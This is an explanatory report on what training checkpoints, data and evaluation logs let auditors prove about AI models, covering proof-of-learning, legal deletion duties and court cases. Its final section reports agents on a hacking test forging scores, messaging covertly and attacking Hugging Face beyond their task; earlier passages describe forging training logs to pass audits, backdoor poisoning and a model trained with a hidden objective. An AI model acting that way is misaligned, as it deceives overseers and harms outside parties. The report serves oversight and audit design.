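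Researchers use only some of the checkpoints available to them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* used 17 of the roughly 1,400 in the Olmo 3 series, more than half of them from the first 100 billion tokens of a run of about 6 trillion. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 per model, all from the first trillion tokens. This suggests that a company could keep frequent checkpoints early in training and fewer later without losing much. That may not hold as well for audits, because these researchers were studying ordinary learning.

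 A fault can come from one bad batch of data at any stage.

Even a series of closely spaced checkpoints may not lead to the finished model. For the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the team ran the middle stage of training several times with the data in different orders and merged the results. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* therefore had to pick one of the merged runs to represent them all. A company that keeps only one of the runs loses part of the model's history.

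Weights-only checkpoints are enough to date a change, but not to find its cause. If an investigator suspects a particular batch of text, the natural test is to go back to the checkpoint before the change, remove the text, and train again from there. She needs a full checkpoint to do this.

### Proof-of-learning, step by step

A company may say that it trained a model on certain data with certain settings. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to check such a claim. They were thinking of disputes over stolen models, and of customers who pay someone else to do their training. The method works like this:

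1. During training, the developer saves the weights every *k* steps. It also logs which items of data went into each batch, a hash of those items, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.
2. The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. When a dispute arises, the verifier checks the starting weights. They should look random, or they should come from an earlier model that has a proof of its own.
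4. The verifier chooses which intervals to check. Jia and colleagues recommended the largest movements in each pass through the data, because they expected a forger's shortcuts to show up as jumps.
5. For each chosen interval, the verifier loads the checkpoint at its start and trains for *k* steps on the logged batches.
6. The verifier measures the distance between the result and the next checkpoint in the log. If the distance is no greater than a tolerance, δ, the interval passes.

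The method is attractive because the verifier repeats only a fraction of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggested using it to check that developers follow rules on very large training runs. The paper also noted that developers would probably refuse to reveal their data, weights and settings, so the checking would have to happen in a place from which the verifier can't remove them.

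### Why a replay needs a tolerance

An audit can't require a rerun of ordinary training to match the original exactly. Computers store weights with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

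*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains how this affects training. A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the lanes in different orders. Chips also differ in whether they round once or twice when they multiply and then add, and whether they treat extremely small numbers as zero. The same seed produces different random numbers on different hardware.

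Tiny discrepancies build up when training is repeated, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Jia and colleagues repeated the entire training of a small image classifier with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. On a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models, the repeat ended up 0.955 from the original. When they replayed one step at a time from saved weights, the error was 0.001. Software settings meant to remove randomness reduced the full-run distance only to 0.569, and they did not help on a larger network.

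A company that deletes its intermediate checkpoints can't count on recreating them by retraining, even if it has kept all the data and code. An auditor has to replay short stretches of training from saved checkpoints and accept results that differ slightly from the originals. The tolerance must be larger than the error in an honest replay and smaller than the distance between unrelated models.

### How forgers used the tolerance

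Jia and colleagues argued that faking a log would take at least as much computing as training the model. Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presented attacks that needed less computing. The attack that worked fills the log with checkpoints so close together that any replay between them ends within the tolerance.

Congyu Fang and all seven people behind the original proposal re-examined it in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They found that this attack depended on a generous tolerance and that a verifier could stop it by checking shorter intervals. But they also found a simpler attack without this weakness. The forger takes a finished model and a set of random weights, logs closely spaced points on the straight line between them as checkpoints, and declares a learning rate close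 to zero. The weights then hardly move in either the verifier's replay of an interval or the forged log, so the two results agree to within δ. This forgery passed even when the verifier checked every interval, although the forger had done no training.

A second attack exploited how the verifier chooses which intervals to check. If the verifier checks the five intervals with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, the forger can compute five genuine intervals with large changes and make up the rest. In the experiments, the verifier picked the five genuine intervals every time.

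These forgers want to pass off a stolen model as their own, but the straight-line attack would also help a company under audit that might want to hide how it trained its own model. The company could list any data in the forged log, so if it had trained on forbidden text, it could list only permitted text. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a subtler version, in which the forger replaces some of the items in a log with others that change the weights in almost the same way. If the verifier tolerates small differences in the weights, a successful replay doesn't prove which data the company used.

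As a partial remedy, Fang and colleagues judged the error relative to how far the weights moved in that interval. A forged interval in which the weights barely move is then allowed almost no error. This stopped every attack known at the time, though they could not prove that it would stop new ones. It also helps if the company has to commit to its data and checkpoints during training, before it knows what it will want to hide.

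### Exact replay, at a price

The other way to close the gap is to train so that a replay matches to the last bit. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn did this for a whole pretraining run, training a model of 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Their software fixes the order of every sum and makes all supported hardware follow the same rounding rules. They hashed the model's state after every step and released a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on a different kind of chip, even a consumer one, and compare the hashes. No single person could repeat the whole run that way, so they plan to have many volunteers check different steps. At the scale they used, training cost about five times as much as with optimised standard software, which a frontier company is unlikely to accept.

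Exact replay takes less computation if the auditor uses the same type of chip and the same software as the developer. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) uses this approach for fine-tuning, where a customer pays a provider to adapt an existing model. The provider hashes a record of every step, including the loss (the model's error on the batch) and the size of the change to the weights, and saves a full checkpoint every few steps. The provider seals the records when training ends, and the auditor then draws steps at random. Most of the draws come from the 15% of steps with the most unusual figures, and the rest come from the whole run. The auditor restores the checkpoint before each chosen step, replays up to that step, and rejects the run if anything differs.

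In the main demonstration, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted a false loss, a false figure for the size of a change, and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps, accepted the first seven, and rejected the run at the eighth, where the provider had reported a change of zero but the replay gave 0.085. Targeted checks caught the other two planted faults. In separate tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly. The settings that make exact replay possible slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13 to 50%, depending on text length.

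Concentrating on odd-looking steps helped find tampered learning rates but not skipped updates. Across six 200-step runs of the 7-billion model, three for each kind of tampering, the 15% of steps that looked oddest contained 9 of 15 steps with a tampered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, the method cut the time for a complete audit by 49% and 67% in two cases of learning-rate tampering, and raised it by 38% for skipped updates. For these figures, the researchers set the number of draws knowing where the tampering was, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

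Xia and colleagues stress that replay needs full checkpoints, not just the weights. They estimate that a full checkpoint in their case takes only about 39 megabytes, because this kind of fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to a frozen model. Saving one every 10 steps for 200 steps takes 0.77 gibibytes. Saving one every 50 steps reduces that to 0.18 gibibytes, but the auditor then has to replay an average of 25.5 steps, rather than 5.5, to reach a chosen step. Pretraining changes every weight, so each full checkpoint is much larger.

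The need for matching equipment also limits how long this kind of audit remains possible. Ten years later, an auditor would have to find a working chip of the same type and install the same software versions. A company that wants its training to remain checkable has to keep that software along with the checkpoints.

### Keeping only the segments that the auditor draws

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check training while deleting most of the checkpoints. The developer first posts a full description of the planned run, then divides the run into segments of 50 steps. For each segment, it saves a full checkpoint at the start, the list of batches, and the weights at the end. After each pass through the data, it publishes a single hash that combines the hashes of all these files. An unpredictable random draw then picks the segments to check, and the developer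 keeps the files for those segments and deletes the rest.

The verifier replays ten segments and judges the error relative to how far the weights moved, as in the remedy from Fang and colleagues. She sets the tolerance by training her own model under the same description, so the whole procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining. The replays themselves take less than 1.5 seconds.

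Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three kinds of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, in 1,620 runs. Some of the simulated cheats reversed part of the training signal, some corrupted part of the data, and some stopped early and invented the rest of the record. The checks rejected every run of the first two types. They rejected 4.4% of honest runs for one kind of network and none for the other two. Invented records were harder to catch:

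| Share of the run that the cheat invented | Highest share that should pass, in theory | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–47% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | None |

If a share *s* of the segments is fake, each draw has at most a 1 − *s* chance of missing the fakes, so the chance that *k* draws all miss them is at most (1 − *s*)^*k*. To catch 95% of the runs in which a tenth of the segments are fake, the verifier needs 29 draws. This number depends on the share that is fake and hardly at all on the length of the run, which is encouraging for large models.

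SciCheck also includes a program that looks for anomalies in the logged statistics of each step. It could not distinguish invented records from honest ones, and neither could two standard detectors. Their scores were at most 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. A company that keeps its training curves but deletes all its checkpoints therefore has very little proof that the training took place as described.

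The scheme needs 5 to 17 times less storage than keeping every checkpoint until verification. For one network with 300,000 parameters, peak storage fell from 2,312 megabytes to 140. This is good evidence that a company doesn't have to keep everything to stay auditable, provided that the draw happens before the deletion and the developer cannot tell when the draws are over. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, once all ten segments have been drawn, the developer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. They suggest giving every segment an independent chance of selection, which would fix this. They have not yet built the public record of hashes, and they did not test the scheme against forgers who design their logs to survive replay.

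Random draws are also unlikely to catch a hidden backdoor planted in a single segment. The check would catch it only if the draw included that segment, which had a probability of 1.5 to 12% in these experiments. If someone suspected the segment a year later, the company would have a hash of it but could not replay it. The company also couldn't use the deleted checkpoints to work out when a fault first appeared. The scheme keeps enough for its own check, but the company has to decide separately what to keep for other investigations.

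### Full checkpoints, weights or neither

| What the auditor wants to know | Checkpoints she needs | What else she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the old model show a newly discovered behaviour? | Weights only, for that version | Software to run it; sometimes its instructions, filters and tools |
| When did a skill or fault appear? | Weights only, in a series | The test; the reading order, to list what the model read in between |
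| Did a particular batch of text cause it? | A full checkpoint from just before | The data, code and settings |
| Did training go as declared? | A full checkpoint at the start of each replayed stretch, and the weights or their hash at the end | The batches, code, settings and software; hashes from the time of training |
| Did the company release the model that it tested? | None beyond the released weights | A hash of the tested weights |
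| Had the model read a certain document by a certain step? | None | The data and the reading order |
| What did the model do on a certain day? | None | The transcripts |

Nobody has yet shown replay working on a frontier model. The demonstrations cover pretraining at 1.6 billion parameters, fine-tuning of small add-ons, and training of much smaller networks for tasks such as classifying images. None covers reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training material. An auditor would need the training transcripts as well as the checkpoints to replay reinforcement learning from saved files.

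Saved weights may well become more useful as people invent new tests, and running them takes no special hardware beyond enough memory. Replaying training from a full checkpoint gets harder every year as chips and software go out of use, so it is best done during training or soon after. Once an independent auditor has replayed a sample and signed the result, the company could strip most full checkpoints down to their weights. Nobody could then replay those stretches of training again, so the company should keep a few full checkpoints in case someone later needs to retrain from one to find the cause of a fault.

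## Training data as evidence, and the duties to delete it

An auditor can use a saved checkpoint to find out what a model does, but she needs the training data to find out what the model was trained on. Companies have more legal reasons to destroy that data than any other record of training.

### What only the data can settle

A model trained on a test's questions and answers can score well by memorizing them, so auditors often want to know whether test questions leaked into the training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes a search of the training text for runs of up to 13 words that also occurred in the tests. A bug had left some of these overlaps in the data, and retraining the model was too expensive. Because the team still had the text, it could score the model separately on the questions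 that had no overlap.

Someone with only the weights has to guess whether a passage was in the training data. She can measure how well the model predicts the passage, on the theory that models predict text better if they were trained on it. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of this method in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* and found that they barely beat chance in most settings. A model that reproduces three pages of a novel word for word was almost certainly trained on some copy of them, but failure to reproduce them is very weak evidence that it wasn't.

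Poisoned text is harder to find because there can be very little of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. A company that keeps only a small sample of its data could therefore miss them. A random 0.1% sample would have a 78% chance of containing none of the 250. A 1% sample would probably contain two or three, but they would be hard to notice among millions of other documents.

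The text of a training file may not be enough to show whether a company obtained it lawfully. The same novel, word for word, can come from a licence, a scanned paperback or a pirate site, so an auditor needs a record of where each file came from. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that companies log the source, collection method and licence terms of every part of the training data, along with any exceptions granted for particular sources.

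An auditor may also need a record of which model generated the training data to trace a behaviour to its origin. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model that preferred owls write lists of numbers, then trained a second model on the lists. The second model also came to prefer owls, but only when both had started from the same base model. An auditor could read every number in that dataset and find nothing about owls, so a one-line note of which model wrote the lists would help her more than the lists themselves.

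### An audit with the training data open

Anthropic ran the best-known test of what an auditor can do with training data. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a bad objective and then asked teams to find it.

The aim was to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers wrote fake documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They trained the model on these documents and then rewarded it for exploiting all but five of the flaws. The model also exploited the remaining five, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just how to exploit particular flaws.

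Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden aim. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

The winners questioned the model, examined its internals with sparse autoencoders (tools that break a network's activity into more readable parts), and searched the data. The search helped because the data contained the fake documents. For example, a document claiming that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate could explain why the model added it to a savoury dish.

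The result supports keeping the data, with two reservations. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show how much either contributed. The researchers had also put a written description of the fault into the training text. If a model picked up a bad aim through reinforcement learning alone, there might be no such document to find, and the auditor would have to search the training transcripts instead.

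### Four ways to keep the data

A company can keep the full corpus it collected, or the filtered and ordered version it trained the model on. It can instead keep only a *manifest*, which lists every document's source, date and hash but not its text, or a prose summary, like the few sentences about training data in a typical system card.

Suppose that in 2024 a crawler copied a hobbyist's web page on mushrooms, which wrongly described a poisonous species as edible. The owner closed the site in 2025. In 2027 a model gives a customer the same advice, and she falls ill.

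With the full corpus, an investigator can find the page that contains the mistake. But a filter may have removed that page before training. To check whether the model was trained on it, she has to rerun the original filtering code with the original settings.

The filtered and ordered version of the training data shows an auditor the exact text the model was trained on, how many times it was used, and at which steps. She can then test the checkpoints on either side of those steps. But she can't see what the filter removed. If a page carried a warning in a sidebar and the cleaning program stripped the sidebar out, the company introduced the error, and she would need the full corpus to prove it.

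The manifest shows that the company collected a page from that address on that day and, if the company recorded it, that the page passed the filter. It doesn't show the page's text, so the investigator would have to find another copy, perhaps on the owner's old laptop, and compare hashes. Web pages often contain advertisements and dates that change with every visit, so a hash of the raw page will hardly ever match a second copy. A hash of the cleaned text is much more likely to match, as long as the company has also kept the cleaning program. The company also has to hash each document separately, because one hash for a file of a million pages can't be used to check a single page.

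The summary might tell her that the company used public web pages collected up to the end of 2024, which she could have guessed.

| Question | Full corpus | Filtered and ordered version | Manifest with hashes | Prose summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company collect the page? | Yes | Only if it passed the filter | Yes | No |
| What did the page say? | Yes | Yes, as cleaned | Only if another copy turns up and matches | No |
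| When did the model read it? | No | Yes | Only if it records the order | No |
| Did a test question leak into training? | Only with the filtering code | Yes | Only exact copies of whole documents | No |
| Did the data include a file already known to be illegal or poisoned? | Yes | Yes, if it passed the filter | Yes, if the hashes match | No |
| Did it include poison that nobody has yet identified? | Perhaps, after a long search | Perhaps, after a long search | No | No |
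| Is a recovered copy of the data complete? | Yes, by comparison | Yes, for the part it covers | Yes | No |

An auditor can learn the most about the model from the filtered and ordered version of the training data, and a surprising amount from the manifest, given its size. A summary helps inform the public, and some AI laws require one, but an auditor can test very little with it.

### Personal data

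Almost any large collection of web text contains names, addresses and stories about real people, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to it in the European Union. Under the *storage limitation* rule in Article 5, an organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The possibility of an unspecified future audit is a weak purpose. A company has a much better case for keeping the text if it announces a fixed audit period, such as five years, explains why it needs the text for that long and denies its product teams access to the files.

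The regulation allows longer storage, with safeguards, for research and for archiving in the public interest. The archiving exception is mainly for bodies with a legal duty to keep public records, so a private AI company would have trouble relying on it. The company could more easily rely on the research exception, but it would have to remove identifying details wherever the research could be done without them.

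Article 17 gives people a right to erasure. They can demand deletion if, for instance, the company no longer needs their data or never had a lawful basis for using it. The company can refuse if the law obliges it to keep the data, if deletion would seriously impair the research, or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

Erasing one person's page does limited damage to the evidence. If the company hashed each document separately, an auditor can still check the other documents against their hashes. The company can replace the page with a short note giving the date and reason for the deletion. The auditor can no longer do an exact replay of the training step that used the page, but she can start from the next full checkpoint and replay everything after it.

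The manifest can also reveal personal information, because web addresses often contain people's names and anyone who can guess a short text can hash the guess and see whether it matches. Engineers can prevent this matching by adding a secret random string to each document before hashing it. If they destroy the string when they erase the document, nobody can test guesses against the remaining hash.

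### Illegal images

Child sexual abuse images are the clearest case for deletion, since possessing them is a crime in most countries. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, which examined LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion captioned links to images that developers had used to train image generators. Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. Many links had already gone dead, so the true number was probably higher. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed.

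Thiel didn't have to look at the images because he relied largely on software that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Unlike ordinary hashes, these fingerprints still match after someone resizes or slightly alters the picture. A company can lawfully keep such fingerprints after destroying the images, and they are enough to show later which known images its dataset contained.

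The law sometimes requires even child sexual abuse material to be kept. American online services that find it must report it and preserve what they reported for a year. In a criminal case, the images stay in the custody of the government or the court, and the defence examines them there.

### The pirated books in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the downloaded files and every copy made from them. Anthropic must complete the destruction within 30 days of final judgment and then certify it in writing to the authors' lawyers. It may keep the copies it scanned. The destruction clause does not override any existing legal duty to preserve evidence.

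In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín counted the destruction among the settlement's benefits to authors. She rejected a request that Anthropic delete its models too, because the settlement didn't extend that far. The court entered final judgment the same day, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), so the 30 days ended on 19 August.

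Whether Anthropic had to destroy everything by then is less clear. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists three notices of appeal, the last from 31 August. Appeals can delay the payments to authors, but they don't obviously delay the destruction, because the agreement counts that period from the judgment itself. Other lawsuits might delay it, since about a hundred authors and publishers who left the settlement have brought their own cases, and Anthropic has to preserve evidence for those. One author who opted out, Daniel Benjamin Gilbert, has asked for the destruction of the pirated copies as well as damages, according to an earlier instalment of the *Update*.

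Destroying the files also makes one of Anthropic's statements harder to check. In the settlement, the company states that no part of either pirate library was in the training data of any language model it has released commercially. If an auditor found one of the books in the training data, Anthropic could reply that the text came from its scanned copy. To tell which copy was used, she would compare the text with the pirated file, looking for the same misprints or missing page. Once that file is destroyed, she can identify the source only if someone hashed the file beforehand and the training records include the hashes of the original files.

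The Works List that the parties drew up survives. It gives the title, author, publisher, copyright registration and standard book number of 482,460 books. It is a kind of manifest and works well for deciding who gets paid, but it has no hashes and leaves out every book whose copyright wasn't registered in time. The pirate collections ran to millions of files. The agreement neither requires nor forbids Anthropic to record hashes before destroying the files.

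### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

News publishers led by *The New York Times* are suing OpenAI in New York over its use of their articles. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs to see how often it reproduced their work, but OpenAI was deleting some of these logs in the ordinary course of business. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order the company to keep everything, but in May she ordered it to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted (Wang, 2025, *Order*).

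The order covered even chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought one could infer that some users delete chats because they have been infringing copyright. That may be true of some users, but the order also covered people who had asked about private matters, such as a divorce or a rash.

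The duty to save new logs lasted until 26 September 2025. The parties agreed to end it, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) made the agreement binding on 9 October. OpenAI must still keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep saving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 websites that the publishers named. The order gives no reason for excluding the European logs, but they come from countries covered by the GDPR or similar laws of their own, so the order no longer makes OpenAI keep logs that those laws may require it to delete.

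The parties then disputed what OpenAI must hand over. In January 2026 Judge Stein upheld an order to produce a sample of 20 million anonymised logs (National Law Review, 2026). In March Judge Wang added 88 million older logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The older logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, so nobody could get the same evidence by testing today's ChatGPT.

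In July the publishers asked for sanctions. The *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) accuses OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, and of continuing to delete logs after the May 2025 order. The publishers want the judge to find that the missing logs would have shown extensive copying. The memorandum gives only the publishers' side, and OpenAI had no immediate comment when the Associated Press reported the filing in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI in a high-stakes copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026).

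The same motion shows that a preserved corpus may be of little use if nobody can search it. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching its training datasets efficiently. The court had it set up a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could inspect the data on OpenAI's laptops. The publishers now allege that OpenAI was able to run such searches all along. One of their first requests had been for a list of every item in the training data. If OpenAI had kept a manifest, it could have answered that request without the sandbox, though the experts would still have needed the text to look for quotations.

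A newer order, in a dispute over song lyrics, is more selective. A federal judge in California told Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million Claude prompts and outputs (Mealey's, *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says*, 2026), chosen at random, half from before 28 January and half from the eight weeks after it. Anthropic must also keep every record from the period that contains certain terms. This method, familiar to archivists, gives the music publishers records to count and leaves other users' chats to the normal deletion schedule.

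### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

OpenAI faces a separate argument over data that it deleted before anyone sued. Judge Stein (2026) recounts in *Opinion & Order* that an employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis in 2018. OpenAI made them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, and trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on them. It stopped using the datasets in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022.

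In March 2024 OpenAI's lawyers told the authors suing the company that it had deleted the datasets because nobody was using them, a reason an archivist would accept for most files. But in January 2025 an OpenAI lawyer testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision. That June the company tried to withdraw its earlier letters and replace them with versions that didn't mention non-use. It later said it couldn't disclose any reasons for the deletion without revealing legal advice.

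In November 2025 Judge Wang ruled that OpenAI had given up its right to keep the lawyers' messages about the deletion secret. Judge Stein overturned this on 6 February 2026, holding that stating that nobody used the data doesn't disclose any legal advice. The authors therefore still don't have the messages. They point out in their brief in *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) that, by its own account, OpenAI has never deleted any other training datasets. If that is right, lack of use is a weak explanation for the deletion, because a company that has trained models for years must have other datasets it no longer uses. As of July 2026, the authors were planning a motion of their own over the destroyed data.

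OpenAI eventually recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors, who say they are incomplete. A manifest from 2021 could have quickly shown whether they are. A written retention schedule would have helped with the dispute over the deletion. If OpenAI had decided in 2020 to delete every dataset a year after its last use, and had done so consistently, it could have produced the schedule as its explanation. The schedule wouldn't have excused a deletion made when the company already expected a lawsuit, because American courts require parties to preserve relevant evidence from that point, which means suspending routine deletion.

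### Whether one copy can satisfy both duties

A manifest, which lists hashes of the training data, comes closest to preserving evidence while letting the company delete the data. It contains no books or pictures, and if the hashes include secret strings, it reveals little about anyone. A company that had to delete data because of an erasure request, a settlement like *Bartz* or the discovery of illegal images could keep the manifest and still show later what it had held. But the manifest can't show what a document said, which auditors would need to know to answer most questions about why a model behaves as it does.

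A sealed copy, encrypted and out of the developers' reach, preserves the text but solves only part of the legal problem. The GDPR counts storage as a use of personal data, so the company still has obligations after sealing the file, though sealing makes longer storage easier to justify. The *Bartz* agreement requires the destruction of all pirated copies of books, including sealed ones. Sealing is also not an option for abuse images. It suits the large remainder of the corpus, which the company may lawfully hold but has no further business reason to open. Moving the copy to an outside custodian, known as escrow, changes who can open it but doesn't make unlawful material lawful.

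A court can hold material that a company isn't allowed to keep. American copyright law lets a judge impound infringing copies while a case is running, together with the records of how the defendant obtained them, and at the end order their destruction "or other reasonable disposition". But a court takes custody for a particular case, so it won't store several terabytes of web text in case someone has a question about it years later.

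When a company must delete material, it can have an outsider examine it first. Before Anthropic destroys the pirated books, an expert acceptable to both sides could hash every file, compare the books with the training data of each released model, and sign a report. The authors would get the deletion, and later auditors would have evidence on whether Anthropic's statement about its models was true. The expert can answer only the questions people think to ask before the deletion, so the company should keep any other material it lawfully can.

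## What evaluation and agent logs can show later

Companies rely mainly on test results to argue that a model is safe to release. A system card might report, for example, that a model solved 60% of the tasks in a hacking test. That figure summarizes thousands of transcripts, and an auditor who sees only the figure can't tell whether it is right.

### Why a score proves little on its own

ExploitGym, a test that OpenAI uses, has 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent (a model that runs commands and uses tools) a known software flaw to exploit. The agent proves its success by submitting a piece of hidden data called a flag, which a scoring program checks.

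In July 2026 a large group of agents worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any that had cheated. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so cheating agents could have earned a perfect score. An auditor would need the transcripts to discover the cheating and the scoring code to see that the scorer did not check for it.

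Faulty tasks also distort a score. In its technical report on the same events, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, despite many attempts. If all 198 are impossible, the best honest score is 78%, and a model that scores 60% has solved 77% of the solvable tasks. The auditor needs the result for each task to calculate this.

The prompt and settings can affect test results even more than the tasks do. OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its assignment during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when the model ran with the instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, instead of the sparser instructions used in research. For the July tests, OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards and given some agents much larger reasoning budgets than customers get. An auditor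 can learn little about the product from such a test's score unless the company has recorded these differences.

The auditor could run the test again if she had the same model version. But if she got 58% instead of 60%, the gap could come from chance, a changed prompt or a mistake in the original count. With the original transcripts and the scoring code, she can recompute the published score without running the model. If another model did the scoring, she also needs that model's version, instructions and outputs.

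### What a complete evaluation record contains

Ojewale and colleagues want companies to log each evaluation with the version of the code and test data, a checksum of the model, the results, and the limitations people knew about when they signed off. For agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) want developers to record every tool call with its parameters and outcome, along with the agent's reasoning, including plans it considered and rejected. This recommendation appears in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement with over 100 contributors from 13 countries.

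Together with the problems in ExploitGym, these recommendations suggest the following record:

| What to keep | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the tested weights | Confirm that the company tested the model it released |
| The tasks, with their version | Find faulty tasks, or ones that leaked into training |
| Instructions, tools, reasoning budget and active safeguards | Compare the test with the product |
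| A list of every run started, including abandoned ones | Check that nobody reported only the best runs |
| Full transcripts, with a time for each action | See how the model reached each answer |
| Final state of the test environment | Check what happened against what the model wrote |
| Scoring code and the score for each run | Recompute the total and see what the scorer ignored |
| The sign-off, with known limitations | Find out what managers knew when they approved the result |

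If a company ran a test five times and kept the transcripts of only one run, those transcripts could be complete and accurate and still mislead an auditor. The list of runs would show that there were four others, but it is easy to overlook because it seems to contain so little.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's July tests unintentionally tested its own record-keeping. From 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, largely to find out how the scorer worked. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

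Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' full written reasoning, and a copy of the message board. The board held 1.2 million entries, mostly file fragments, which the researchers pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

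They needed both records because the board showed what agents told one another and the transcripts showed why. For example, many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway.

The researchers received the fullest set of transcripts on 15 August. Under a 30-day deletion rule, OpenAI would have erased every transcript from the period under investigation by 12 August, unless someone had suspended the rule. Even a three-month rule would barely have been long enough, because the first event in OpenAI's timeline, when an agent wrote a file to the server, happened on 20 April, 90 days before the alert.

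To find out how the behaviour arose, OpenAI reviewed transcripts from millions of past training and evaluation runs. It found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased during training runs that contributed to the main model. It also found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more serious, though not much more common. Wijk and colleagues did not check these findings because their investigation did not cover the origins of the behaviour.

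Records of failed attempts also proved useful, though an archivist might well have discarded thousands of failures at the same tasks as repetitive. OpenAI could identify the 198 unsolved tasks only because it had results from many earlier attempts. These tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, which helps explain why so many agents looked for another way to pass.

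Some of the most important evidence is about the decisions people made. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Anyone judging OpenAI's conduct would want to know who gave that advice and what they had seen. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging who assessed each incident, what evidence they consulted and what they decided. The outside researchers had no mandate to examine OpenAI's response, so the public has only the company's account.

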